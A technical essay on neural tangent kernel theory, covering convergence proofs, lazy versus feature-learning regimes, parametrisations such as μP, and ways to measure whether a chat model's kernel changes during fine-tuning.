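The concentration step uses the matrix Bernstein inequality, which bounds the probability that a sum of independent random matrices is far from its expected value. The inequality needs an upper bound on their variance, and the standard choice is the square of the largest possible size of one neuron's contribution. With 16 training points this is 1,024, while Zhu estimates the actual variance at about 20. The sharper bound was already in textbooks, but writing the inequality in Lean made the variance an explicit input, which made the gap easy to see.

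Keeping the kernel within 0.3 of its expected value for 16 points requires about 400,000 neurons with the standard choice and 7,500 to 11,200 with the sharper one. For 32 points, the requirement drops from 1.7 million to between 14,000 and 18,000. Across both cases, the sharper choice reduces the number of neurons by a factor of 36 to 121. Lean certifies the inequality, but these factors are numerical estimates. Zhu has not yet built the sharper bound into the main theorem, and doing so would not change the 10¹⁵ figure, which comes from the drift condition.

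The other gap concerns the error from replacing a network with its linearised version. The usual proof bounds this error by half the network's maximum curvature times the square of the distance the parameters travel. Both quantities depend on the norm, the rule for measuring the size of a change in many parameters. The sup norm takes the largest change in any single neuron, so a change of size 1 can move every neuron by 1. Zhu calculates that the curvature then grows as √n, where n is the width. If the bound on the distance travelled does not shrink with width, the error bound grows as √n too, although theorists expect the error to shrink as 1/√n. The Euclidean norm takes the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a change of size 1 cannot move every neuron by 1. The curvature then shrinks as 1/√n, and so does the error bound.

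As Zhu notes, this shows that one route to a proof fails, but the network may still be close to its linearised version. The sup-norm argument can still be made to work, because in the main theorem each neuron moves by order 1/√n, and √n times the square of that is again of order 1/√n.

Zhu's files also contain an older sup-norm result that assumes small curvature. Lean accepts it because the conclusion follows from that assumption. But by Zhu's calculation, the assumption cannot hold with a constant that stays fixed as the network widens. Even after a computer has checked a proof, someone still has to check whether any network meets the theorem's conditions.

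### Earlier proofs made different trades

Zhu's argument builds on several proofs that appeared within a few months of the NTK paper. *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (Du, Poczós and colleagues, 2018) studies a ReLU network with one hidden layer, where only that layer is trained. The network's kernel depends on which neurons are active on each input. Du and colleagues showed that if no weight vector moves far, few neurons switch on or off, so the kernel hardly changes. Unlike Jacot and colleagues, they covered ReLU and unlimited training time, but only for this shallow network.

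Du and colleagues' sufficient width is of order N⁶/(λ₀⁴δ³). With N = 16, λ₀ = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, that is about 3 × 10¹⁸ before multiplying by an unstated constant, and doubling the number of examples multiplies it by 64. They used only the simplest probability bounds to keep the proof clean, and expected better bounds to reduce this width. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, Arora, Du and colleagues (2019) analysed both the path of training and the performance on new data for networks with one hidden layer.

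In *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization*, Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018) proved that, for deep networks, a width polynomial in the number of examples, the number of layers and the reciprocal of the smallest distance between two inputs is enough. Their results cover ReLU, training on small batches, cross-entropy, and convolutional and residual architectures. Their condition on the data, that no two inputs are identical, is easier to check than λ₀ because anyone can measure the distance between two inputs. As Allen-Zhu and colleagues point out, no network can fit two identical inputs with different labels, and text contains many identical passages that continue differently.

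They did not optimise the polynomials, which they acknowledged are "quite large". They attributed this mostly to their worst-case treatment of the kink in ReLU and expected much better bounds for smooth activations. Zhu's theorem uses a smooth activation and still needs 10¹⁵ neurons for 16 points, though its proof is separate and loose in its own ways.

### Sufficient widths are not necessary ones

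All these theorems have the form "if the network is at least this wide, training behaves like this", so they don't apply to narrower networks. A model with 10,000 neurons per layer is too narrow for Zhu's theorem, so its developer cannot cite the theorem as a guarantee. A critic cannot cite it as evidence that the model's kernel moves either, because the theorem's conclusion may hold even when its width condition is not met.

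There is good evidence that the proofs require far more width than is needed. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, the outputs of networks with 8,192 neurons per layer, trained on 128 examples, followed the predicted curves. If λ₀ did not change, scaling Zhu's drift condition from 16 examples to 128 would give about 10¹⁹ neurons. The architectures differ, but that hardly matters when the gap is about fifteen orders of magnitude. More recently, Guillen, Misof and Gerken (2025), in *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams*, calculated the first correction to the kernel's statistics at finite width and found that the corrected values match sampled networks from a width of about 20. This shows that the theory can be accurate for networks much smaller than any that the convergence theorems cover. It does not mean that the kernel is fixed at width 20, since the correction describes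 how the kernel departs from its limit.

To show that a theorem's conclusion is false, someone has to prove or measure a change in the kernel during training. Such results exist for several of the conditions.

### Cross-entropy and long training

Under cross-entropy, the outputs keep growing late in training because the loss approaches zero only as they go to infinity. In linear models with more parameters than data, gradient descent on squared loss stops at the solution nearest its starting point, while under cross-entropy the parameters keep growing and their direction ends up independent of the start (reviewed in Seleznova, 2024, *Analyzing Training Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*).

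Yu, Tian and Chen (2025), in *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems*, proved that when fully connected or residual ReLU networks of any finite width are trained long enough with cross-entropy loss, the kernel moves away from its fixed limit. They argue by contradiction. If the kernel stayed near its limit forever, its eigenvalues would stay positive and the training error would go to zero. That would require the outputs to grow without bound, which would make some weights, and therefore the kernel, grow without bound too, contradicting the assumption.

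The theorem rules out convergence to a fixed kernel over unlimited time, but it does not show that the kernel changes much. It requires the gap between the empirical and limiting kernels to reach at least λ₀/(2N²) at some point, which is only about 0.0001 for 16 examples and λ₀ = 0.05. The experiments suggest that the change can be large. Yu and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers of 2,000 neurons on six points with alternating labels, for 10,000 passes through the data. The outputs grew at all six points, and the kernel moved away from its starting values. The kernel also diverged in a network 500 neurons wide that learned to tell odd from even handwritten digits over 100,000 passes. Yu and colleagues left open whether the kernel grows without limit, and how fast.

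Early in training, a wide network's kernel stays close to its limit even under cross-entropy, which is why Allen-Zhu and colleagues could prove that wide classifiers reach perfect training accuracy in a finite number of steps. A short fine-tuning run may end before the kernel moves away from its limit, so a claim about a classifier or a language model should specify how long training lasts.

### Large steps and weight decay

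In *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel*, Hanin and Nica (2019) note that the equation dr/dt = −K r holds only to first order in the learning rate when steps have finite size. They also report that wide networks trained with a large initial learning rate often did better than the infinite-width kernel predicted, and suggest that the kernel may have adapted to the data.

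A linearised network cannot settle if the learning rate times the kernel's largest eigenvalue exceeds 2, as it does with η = 0.1 and an eigenvalue of 25. If the real network still settles down to a good fit at that learning rate, its kernel must have changed, with the largest eigenvalue falling to 20 or less.

Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, changes the kernel however wide the network is. In a very wide lazy network, fitting the data hardly moves an individual weight, so decay causes most of its change. After T steps a typical weight is about e^(−ηγT) times its starting value, where η is the learning rate and γ is the decay coefficient. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying all the weights by a common factor multiplies the kernel by that factor to the power 2(L − 1), where L is the number of layers of weights. With η = 0.0003, γ = 0.1 and 10,000 steps,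 the weights shrink to 74% of their starting size, and the kernel falls to 55% of its starting size with two layers of weights and 9% with five. A penalty on the distance from the starting weights avoids the problem, because it does not pull the weights towards zero.

### Depth and initialisation

The original theorem holds the depth fixed while the width grows. Hanin and Nica let both grow in fully connected ReLU networks and showed that the kernel's behavior depends on d/n, the ratio of depth to width. The mean square of K(x, x) over random initializations, divided by the square of its mean, is of order e^(5d/n). After the first training step on a single example, the average relative change in K(x, x) is of order (d²/(n n₀)) e^(5d/n), where n₀ is the input dimension. At fixed depth this change shrinks as 1/n, as the original theory requires. If depth grows in proportion to width, the kernel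 remains random however large the network is. If the input dimension also grows in proportion, the first step changes the kernel by an amount comparable to the kernel itself. These results are compatible with the deep-network theorem of Allen-Zhu and colleagues, which assumes that width grows much faster than depth.

Seleznova and Kutyniok (2022), in *Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit*, derived exact formulas for the spread of the kernel in the limit of large depth and width. With ReLU, the common starting variance of 2/width and inputs of much lower dimension than the width, they give:

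| Depth ÷ width | Example | Standard deviation of K(x, x), relative to its mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 20 layers of 2,000 neurons | 19% |
| 0.1 | 20 layers of 200 neurons | 67% |
| 1 | 100 layers of 100 neurons | 740% |

The average kernel does not show how much the kernel varies between random initializations. Hanin and Nica's formula for the mean of K(x, x) does not contain the width, and Guillen and colleagues have since proved that this diagonal of the kernel needs no finite-width correction for activations such as ReLU. Someone who checks only the average could therefore conclude that a narrow, deep network matches the theory perfectly. These formulas apply to plain fully connected networks, and Hanin and Nica left convolutional and residual networks to later work. The ratio of depth to width can also serve as the basis for a theory that allows feature learning.

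The variance of the initial weights matters as much as the depth. If that variance is σ²/width, gradients in a ReLU network shrink as they pass back through the layers when σ² is below 2 (the ordered phase) and grow when it is above 2 (the chaotic phase). The common choice of σ² = 2 is the edge of chaos. Seleznova and Kutyniok proved that when depth grows with width, the kernel becomes deterministic and stays constant through the first training step only in the ordered phase.

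Deep networks train poorly when they start in the ordered phase. Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau (2019), in *Mean-field Behaviour of Neural Tangent Kernel for Deep Neural Networks*, took the width to infinity first and then increased the depth. In the ordered and chaotic phases, the kernel approaches a single constant for all pairs of inputs exponentially fast in the depth, and so loses the information that distinguishes them. On the edge of chaos it also loses this information, but far more slowly. Consistent with this, in their test on handwritten digits the 30-layer linearised network learned only when it started on the edge of chaos. At 300 layers its accuracy stayed at about 10%, no better than random guessing, for every starting variance, while ordinary training still succeeded on the edge of chaos. For very deep, plain networks, then, the starting variance that keeps the kernel fixed also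 makes it useless, while the kernel can vary at the starting variance where the real network learns.

The theorem covers only one step of gradient descent on one example, so it does not guarantee that the kernel stays fixed through full training in the ordered phase. Seleznova and Kutyniok trained networks with 20 layers of 300 neurons on handwritten digits for thousands of passes with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's step. The kernel changed noticeably even in the ordered phase. Its scores rose for pairs of images of the same digit relative to pairs of different digits, so training had altered which inputs influence one another. The developer's argument about transcripts and weapons questions relies on this not happening.

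## Working out which regime a network's setup puts it in

Whether a network's kernel stays fixed depends on how far its parameters must move to bring the output to its target. Width alone does not decide this, since a model with two parameters can train lazily and an infinitely wide network can learn features. According to Lavie and colleagues, that distance depends on how the initial scale, the learning rate and the width relate to one another. Developers choose all three before training, so a reader can find them in the training configuration.

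### How a large multiplier keeps a model near its linearisation

In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach take almost any smooth model h with starting weights w₀, subtract its starting output, and multiply the rest by a number α:

f(w) = α ( h(w) − h(w₀) )

Suppose a network's output is f = αh, where α is a fixed scale factor and h is the unscaled output, and f starts at zero. To bring f to a target of order 1, h only has to change by about 1/α. If α is large, a small change in the weights is enough, and h is nearly linear in the weights over that range. "On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming" proves that in any fixed training time the weights move by at most order 1/α, and the outputs of the model and its linearised version differ by at most order 1/α.

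The smallest example has two weights, u and v, which both start at 1:

f = α(uv − 1), with target 1

The gradient is α(v, u), so the kernel is α²(u² + v²), which starts at 2α². The two weights stay equal during training, which ends when uv = 1 + 1/α. By then the kernel has grown by a fraction of exactly 1/α.

| α | Each weight at the end | Kernel at the start | Kernel at the end | Change in kernel |
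|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 2 | 4 | 100% |
| 10 | 1.05 | 200 | 220 | 10% |
| 100 | 1.005 | 20,000 | 20,200 | 1% |

The subtraction is essential because, without it, the output αuv starts at α and has to reach 1, so uv must fall to 1/α. The kernel then shrinks by 90% at α = 10 and by 99% at α = 100.

The size of the target matters too. With α = 10 and a target of 10, uv would again have to double, and so would the kernel. For squared loss, Chizat and colleagues use a single number: the distance from the starting output to the target, times the model's curvature, divided by the square of its slope. In the original example this number is 1/(2α). Training is lazy if this number is far below 1, but can also be lazy when it isn't.

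Scaling up all the starting weights has a similar effect. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling the weights in each of five layers multiplies the output by 2⁵ = 32, which acts like α = 32 as long as the starting output stays small.

### Where width comes in

In a network with one hidden layer, the output is a sum over n neurons multiplied by a scaling factor. With the kernel theory's factor of 1/√n, each weight moves by only about 1/√n during training. With a factor of 1/n, each weight's gradient is of order 1/n, so the developer has to multiply the learning rate by n for training to make progress. Each weight then moves by order 1, however wide the network is.

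The two scalings differ in S, the number of neurons times the typical size of one neuron's contribution to the output. S is roughly the output the network would give if every contribution had the same sign. At a random start the signs are mixed, so the contributions mostly cancel. To reach a target of order 1, training only has to change each contribution by about 1/S of its size.

| | Output divided by √n | Output divided by n |
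|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | constant | proportional to n |
| S at 10,000 neurons | 100 | 1 |
| Starting output at 10,000 neurons | order 1 | about 0.01 |
| Movement of each weight | about 0.01 | order 1 |

In the two-weight example, S equals α, which gives the 1/α in the table above. Several analyses use the same quantity under different symbols. Chizat and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer becomes lazy whenever S grows without bound as the network widens. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* gives the same boundary for heavily overparametrised models whose hidden units each multiply several weights, with lazy training if S goes to infinity and rich training if S stays near 1.

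Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2020), in *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, tested the boundary on deeper networks and real images. They trained networks with three hidden layers to sort 10,000 small pictures of clothes into two groups. They subtracted each network's starting output, kept the factor of 1/√n and varied an extra multiplier α over 11 orders of magnitude at many widths, so S was α√n. After they rescaled the test errors to run from 0 to 1, the curves for different widths coincided when plotted against α√n. For large α√n, the error matched that of a kernel frozen at the start of training. The boundary lay where α is of order 1/√n, as expected from the one-layer argument.

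Width looked like the cause of laziness because the kernel theory fixes α at 1, so S grows as √n and a wider network is always lazier. If α instead shrinks as 1/√n, S and the regime stay the same as the network widens.

Geiger and colleagues also estimated when features start to change, using a scaling argument that they do not present as a proof. By their argument, training is nearly linear up to a time proportional to α√n. A network with large α√n fits its data and stops before then, while one with small α√n keeps training, and its weights and kernel change substantially. A kernel that is constant early in a run can therefore change later.

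### Same training error, different function

Two networks can fit the same training data perfectly and give different outputs on other inputs. *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2020) shows how the scale of the initial weights affects which perfect fit gradient descent finds. The paper's simplest model is a linear regression in which each coefficient is the difference of two squared weights, and all the weights start at the same value α. With large α, gradient descent finds the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, which is the kernel solution. As α goes to zero, it finds the perfect fit with the smallest sum of absolute values, a criterion that tends to set most coefficients to zero and that no fixed kernel implements.

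Suppose the only training example says that 2β₁ + β₂ = 2. Their formula gives:

| Starting scale α | β₁ | β₂ |
|---|---|---|
| very large | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.01 |

All four models fit the example. On a new input that contains only the second quantity, the first model outputs 0.40 and the last outputs 0.01. So a claim about a model's behavior away from its training data depends on the scale at which training began.

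Small starting weights help when few inputs matter. If 5 of 1,000 inputs are relevant, the solution reached from small weights needs about 35 examples and the kernel solution about 1,000, ignoring constants. But training from tiny weights is slow because zero is a saddle point of the loss. For some problems, a two-layer model gets close to the sparse solution only from exponentially small weights, although deeper models can start from larger ones. In experiments with deep ReLU networks, Woodworth and colleagues found that standard starting weights lay at the edge of the kernel regime. They suggest that starting there is a good compromise between generalisation and ease of training.

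The evidence on which regime classifies images better is mixed. Chizat and colleagues multiplied the outputs of two widened convolutional networks by 10 million to make them train lazily. Test accuracy on a standard set of small photographs was 57% and 62%, compared with 91% and 90% when the same architectures were trained normally. The lazy networks also reached only 55% and 61% on their training images, which the researchers attribute to a badly conditioned linearised model. The gap therefore reflects slow optimisation as well as fixed features. Other linear methods with fixed features reached 82% to 84%.

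Geiger and colleagues found that the better regime depends on the architecture. Their fully connected networks usually did better when lazy, while a convolutional network did better on small photographs when it learned features. They also report a companion study in which a convolutional network was trained on handwritten digits. Its error fell as the number of examples to the power −1/3 in the lazy regime and −1/2 in the feature-learning regime. At those rates, 100 times as much data would reduce the error to 22% of its original value in the lazy regime and 10% with feature learning. These are small networks from 2019 and 2020. In 2026, Lavie and colleagues wrote that feature learning can substantially reduce the data a network needs when its starting kernel suits the task poorly.

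### Kernel limits and feature-learning limits

Deep networks have a scale for every layer, so there are many ways to let the width go to infinity. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, classified a large family of them, in which exponents set how the multiplier on each layer's weights, the weights' initial size and the learning rate change as powers of the width. They call a parametrisation stable if the activations and outputs stay bounded as the width grows, and non-trivial if the network's function changes during training. They proved that every stable, non-trivial parametrisation in the family has an infinite-width limit that either learns features or follows kernel gradient descent, but not both.

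The theorem covers:

- fully connected networks with tanh or a smoothed version of ReLU
- stochastic gradient descent, with a loss whose derivative is continuous
- a training time that does not grow with the width

The restriction on activations is needed because training only the first layer of a linear network can move its features while the output still follows a fixed kernel.

The proof assigns each parametrisation a number r such that the last hidden layer's activations move by about n^(−r). Feature learning survives in the limit only if r = 0. The kernel theory's parametrisation has r = ½, so at 10,000 neurons the activations move by about 1%. No infinite-width limit in the family gives a kernel method with a small permanent correction, and such corrections apply only to finite networks.

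Yang and Hu conclude that, in a kernel limit, pretraining leaves the last hidden layer's features essentially as they were at random initialization, so a model that reuses them with a new output layer for a new task gains nothing from pretraining. In their test on word embeddings, the kernel limit's representations of American cities and states were close to random, while wide feature-learning networks separated the cities from the states. If pretraining visibly helps a chat model, that pretraining was not close to the kernel limit, though the later fine-tuning run might be.

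The standard parametrisation, PyTorch's default, starts the output weights at size 1/√n, where n is the network's width, and does not scale the output further. Its limit is a kernel limit if the learning rate shrinks as 1/n. If the learning rate shrinks only as 1/√n, the hidden activations do move by order 1, but the output is of order √n after one step.

Yang and Hu's alternative is the maximal-update parametrisation (μP), which makes two changes to the standard one:

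- divide the output by a further √n
- multiply the input layer's learning rate by n

The base learning rate can then stay constant as the width grows. The smaller output lets the hidden layers change, and the faster-learning input layer offsets gradients that would otherwise shrink with width. Each layer's update then changes the activations by order 1, the most it can without a blow-up. Yang and Hu proved that no other stable member of the family does this in every layer while also letting the initial output weights contribute fully to the change in the output. For one hidden layer, μP is equivalent to dividing the output by n. When Yang and Hu trained ReLU networks of various widths on small photographs, the largest usable learning rate fell as 1/n in the standard parametrisation but stayed constant in μP.

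*A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (2023) extends a closely related uniqueness result to transformers and to optimisers such as Adam. According to *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023), the classification also applies to adaptive optimisers, but the alternative to feature learning is then a more general "operator" regime, because Adam's updates are not proportional to the gradient. A wide network trained with Adam can therefore keep its features fixed without performing kernel regression.

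### Balance between layers

So far, the two weights in the small example have been equal. Suppose instead that they start at u = 10 and v = 0.1, with α = 1. The starting output is still zero and uv still has to double, but the kernel u² + v² goes from 100.01 to 100.07, a change of 0.06% rather than the 100% with equal weights. Here v doubles while u barely moves, and u² makes up almost all of the kernel.

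In *Get rich quick* (2024), Kunin, Raventós and colleagues solved such models exactly. When training steps are very small, the difference between the two layers' squared weights, each multiplied by the other layer's learning rate, stays constant. An initial imbalance therefore persists throughout training, and a developer can also create one by giving the layers different learning rates.

In linear networks, fast feature learning requires balanced layers. ReLU networks behave differently because their kernel also depends on which neurons are active on each input. If the output weights start much larger than the input weights, the small input weights turn quickly towards useful directions, neurons switch on and off, and the kernel changes even though the weights move only a short distance. If the input weights start larger instead, their directions stay almost fixed and training is lazy, at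 least until rescaling the neurons can no longer improve the fit. Kunin and colleagues trained a wide ReLU network to imitate a narrow one with 100-dimensional inputs. The test loss was lowest when the overall initial scale was small and the output weights started larger than the input weights.

Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, solved two-layer linear networks with many inputs and outputs, assuming that the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance and that a single number λ describes the imbalance between the layers. When λ = 0, the network ends up with task-specific features regardless of the overall size of its starting weights. Large starting weights also made the kernel move more in the two-weight example without the subtraction.

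The network's shape matters when λ is far from zero. A network that narrows from input to output is lazy if its output weights dominate. If its input weights dominate, it looks lazy at first and learns features later. A network that widens shows the reverse pattern. *Learning reshapes power-law anisotropy in internal representations* (2026) also associates feature learning with a second layer that starts larger than the first, combined with a high value of the parameter that controls how strongly features change.

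### Depth and the optimiser

In a residual network, each block adds its output to a running total. Developers often scale down these contributions as the number of blocks L grows. *Learning Rate Transfer and Feature Learning Across Depth for Constrained Spectral Optimizers* (2026) compares three choices of this scaling for Scion, an optimiser that constrains the size of each layer's update. Only the 1/L scaling gave complete and stable feature learning. It also gave the best overall losses for a small language model, though that comparison used a single random seed. With 1/√L scaling, training approached the linearised regime at a rate of 1/√L as depth grew.

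Noise can end lazy training that the scales would otherwise allow. *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD* (2026) proves that if random noise is added to the labels at each step, every neuron in a network of n neurons will very probably move more than 1/√n from its start. The theorem establishes this at 384√(log n) / (σ²η²√n) steps, where σ is the size of the noise and η is the learning rate. With 10,000 neurons, σ = 1 and η = 0.01, that is about 117,000 steps, which a long training run can exceed.

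The effect of the output multiplier α is hard to separate from that of the learning rate. In the two-weight example, the kernel is 10,000 times larger at α = 100 than at α = 1, so the largest stable learning rate falls from 1 to 0.0001. Researchers who vary α therefore usually divide the learning rate by α². *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (2026) reports that this correction is valid only for squared loss with plain stochastic gradient descent. Common implementations of AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, multiply the decay by the learning rate, so the correction also changes the strength of the decay and can reverse a conclusion. In the paper's experiments on grokking, in which a network generalises long after it has memorised its training data, a higher output multiplier delayed grokking with the correction, but a lower one delayed it at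 a fixed learning rate.

### Reading a configuration

The table lists the settings to look for. None is decisive alone, because a change in one can offset another.

| Setting | Keeps the kernel nearly fixed | Lets the kernel change |
|---|---|---|
| Output multiplier relative to the size of the targets | Large, with a starting output near zero | Small |
| Output scaling with width | 1/√n | 1/n, with a matching learning rate |
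| Learning rate in the standard parametrisation | Shrinks as 1/n | Shrinks more slowly |
| Overall size of starting weights | Large, with a starting output near zero | Small |
| Balance of layers in a shallow ReLU network | Input weights larger | Output weights larger, overall scale small |
| Scaling of residual blocks with depth | 1/√L | 1/L |
| Optimiser | Small steps, no noise or weight decay | Large steps, label noise or weight decay |
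| Loss and training length | Squared loss or a short run | Cross-entropy and a long run |

The configuration of a network in the standard parametrisation often doesn't show which regime the network is in. The kernel limit assumes that the learning rate falls as 1/n, where n is the width, but practitioners usually tune it for each model. A network of ordinary width can then learn features even though its infinite-width limit does not. A developer who cites the network's width as evidence of a fixed kernel should also show that the learning rate followed the 1/n rule.

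If the configuration specifies μP, the argument from width fails, because μP keeps features moving at any width. Developers adopt it largely because hyperparameters tuned on a small model carry over to a larger one. But μP fixes only how the scales change with width and leaves the constants free, so a μP network of any given width can still train almost lazily if the developer sets the output multiplier high enough. In the two-weight example, a multiplier of 100 held the change in the kernel to 1%.

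Most of these rules assume random starting weights, which the chat model fine-tuned on customer-service transcripts does not have. The test by Chizat and colleagues, based on the distance to the target, the curvature and the slope, does not need that assumption. A short distance favours lazy training, so the kernel is more likely to move if the transcripts teach the model something new than if it already answers much as they do. However, the test is for squared loss, and the curvature of a large language model is hard to compute, so the developer would do better to compare the kernel before and after the run.

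## Measuring whether the kernel stayed fixed during training

To find out whether fine-tuning changed the chat model's kernel, the developer needs a fixed sample of inputs and copies of the weights saved at the start of the run, at a few points during it and at the end. The sample should include the inputs the claim is about, so it needs weapons questions as well as transcripts. The developer can then compute the empirical NTK from each saved copy and measure how much it changed. The developer can also train the linearised network on the same data as the real one and compare their outputs. The kernel comparison checks the theory's assumption that the kernel stays fixed, and the output comparison shows how much a violation affects the model's behaviour.

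### Comparing two kernels

The usual measure is the kernel distance, which Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, define as one minus the cosine of the angle between two kernel matrices:

distance(K, K′) = 1 − Σ_ij K_ij K′_ij / ( ‖K‖ ‖K′‖ )

Here ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For NTK matrices the distance lies between 0 and 1.

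Suppose training takes the kernel on two inputs from [[1, 0.5], [0.5, 1]] to [[3, −1], [−1, 3]]. Multiplying the matrices entry by entry and summing gives 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 3 = 5. The product of their norms is √2.5 × √20 = 7.07, so the distance is 1 − 5/7.07 = 0.29. Because the off-diagonal entries changed sign, a gradient step that raises the output on one input now lowers the output on the other, whereas at the start it raised both.

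If every kernel entry had tripled, the distance would be 0. The final prediction of kernel regression would not change either, because the factor of three cancels in k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ y. But training would run three times as fast, and a step on a transcript would move the answer to a weapons question three times as far for the same error. The kernel's size therefore needs a separate measure, such as the ratio of the norms, which is 2.83 in the example above. *Truth or Backpropaganda?* (2019) reports the norm and the correlation separately when comparing kernels.

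The kernel distance can be small even when the score that a safety claim depends on has changed substantially. For example, if the kernel for a transcript and a weapons question goes from [[1, 0], [0, 1]] to [[1, 0.2], [0.2, 1]], the distance is only 0.02, but the score between the two inputs has risen from 0 to 0.2. The developer should report the scores between transcripts and weapons questions separately, as fractions of each input's score with itself.

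Patterns that all inputs share cause a similar problem. In the digit kernel that Jacot and colleagues measured, the first eigenvalue was 42 times the second. If training erased the second pattern and left the first unchanged, the distance computed from those two patterns alone would be about 0.0003. Subtracting the row and column averages before comparing removes most of a nearly constant pattern.

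Kernel distance also does not show whether the kernel moved towards the task. Researchers measure that with kernel–target alignment, yᵀKy / (‖K‖ ‖y‖²), where y is the vector of labels. If the two inputs in the first example have labels 1 and −1, the alignment rises from 0.32 to 0.89, so the new kernel separates them much better.

### What the kernel costs to compute

A network with several outputs has a gradient for each output on each input, so each input needs one backward pass per output. A classifier with 60 million parameters and 10 classes has 6,000 gradients for 600 images, which take about 1.4 terabytes to store at four bytes per number. A language model has one output for every token in its vocabulary, often 100,000 or more, at every position in the text.

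Evaluators therefore cut the problem down in one of several ways:

- They pick a single number per input, such as the log-probability of one particular answer. The kernel then describes changes in that number only.
- They use some of the layers. The full NTK is a sum of one kernel per layer, so a part that stays fixed does not show that the total did. The final layer's part is the cheapest, because it consists of inner products between the last hidden activations and needs no backward passes.
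- They project each gradient onto random directions. With 10,000 directions, the error in a score is around 1% of the product of the two gradients' lengths, which is too coarse if the claim depends on smaller scores.
- They multiply the kernel by chosen vectors without ever writing out the gradients, which is enough to estimate its norm or its largest eigenvalues.

*The Global Empirical NTK* (2026) used this last, matrix-free approach on pretrained Pythia language models with 70 to 410 million parameters. Two independent ways of computing the kernel of the models' hidden states agreed to within one part in 10,000. This shows that the calculation is feasible at this size, but the paper did not track the kernel through training.

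### Training the linearised network beside the real one

The linearised network starts from the same weights as the real one and trains on the same batches in the same order, at the same learning rate. Automatic differentiation can compute the linearised network's output in a single forward pass, without storing the gradients. If the kernel description holds, the two networks' outputs on held-out inputs should stay close.

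Samarin, Roth and Belius (2020), in *On the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel*, ran this test on the convolutional networks LeNet and AlexNet. They used squared loss, partly because cross-entropy makes a network drift away from its linearised version late in training. For LeNet on handwritten digits, they plotted the output for the correct class on individual validation images. At the standard width, the outputs of LeNet and its linearised version diverged immediately. They grew more alike as the network widened, but still did not match at five times the standard width.

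After 100 passes through the data, the linearised networks were also less accurate on new images:

| Network and data | Accuracy gap at standard width | Accuracy gap at largest width tested |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet, handwritten digits | 6.0 points | 0.5 points (60 times wider) |
| LeNet, small photographs | 20.2 points | 13.2 points (60 times wider) |
| AlexNet, photographs of ten kinds of snake | 18.6 points | 17.8 points (4 times wider) |

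Comparing accuracies is a cruder test than comparing outputs because the accuracy gap also depends on how well each network trained. The linearised AlexNet reached only 54.7% accuracy on its own training images. Raising its learning rate from 0.1 to 1 narrowed the gap at standard width from about 25 points to the 18.6 in the table. Samarin and colleagues suspect that the linearised network trained poorly because the gradients of different images are too nearly dependent for gradient descent to fit the labels in reasonable time. They also could not rule out that a much smaller learning rate would have kept the real networks closer to their linearised versions, though they think feature learning is the main reason for the mismatch.

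Fort and colleagues measured how good the kernel had become at different points in training. They trained a 20-layer residual network on a benchmark of small photographs, linearised it partway through, and continued training only the linearised version. When they linearised after three or four passes through the data, the resulting error was at most a third of the error with the kernel from the random start. When they linearised after 30 to 90 of the usual 200 passes, the linearised version did as well as ordinary training to the end.

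They also tested whether large steps alone explained the difference, by continuing to train the real network at a learning rate of 0.001 instead of 0.1. The real network still beat its linearised version, but only if the two were split within the first few passes through the training data. For later splits, a kernel taken from the partly trained network described slow training well.

Another check, which takes almost no extra effort, is to load the parameters learned by training the linearised network into the real network. If the linearisation is accurate, they should also work there. When Fort and colleagues tried this with a wider residual network, the accuracy did not improve at all.

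### The kernel moves fastest at the beginning

Fort and colleagues also measured how fast the kernel changed. They took the distance between copies of the kernel 0.4 passes apart and divided it by the time between them to get a kernel velocity. The velocity was high at first, fell within two to three passes, and then settled at a low but nonzero value. The learning rate usually drops during such runs, which could itself slow the kernel's change, so they repeated the experiment with a constant learning rate and saw the same pattern. Other image networks, including a six-layer convolutional network trained with Adam, behaved similarly.

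A developer who saves the first copy after a few passes would miss most of the kernel's early movement and find only slow drift. The first copy must come from the weights at which the theory linearises the network. For a claim about fine-tuning, those are the weights of the finished chat model just before the run, so the kernel's movement during pretraining does not matter.

Measurements on transformers, the architecture behind current language models, are fewer and smaller. *Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (2026) tracked the NTK of a vision transformer on 10 training points through 800 passes. The kernel changed mostly in the first 50 passes, and from pass 219 on the matrices looked virtually identical. This resembles the early movement in the image networks, although ten points give a matrix of only 55 distinct numbers. Even if the kernel settles early, a prediction made from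 the starting weights would be justified only if the kernel had never moved.

Evidence is mixed on whether the kernel stays fixed when a pretrained language model is trained further. *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) found that kernel–target alignment rose as BERT-small was fine-tuned to classify 1,024 film reviews. By contrast, *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning hardly changed the kernel of a 3-billion-parameter chat model, measured on 256 samples across some of its layers.

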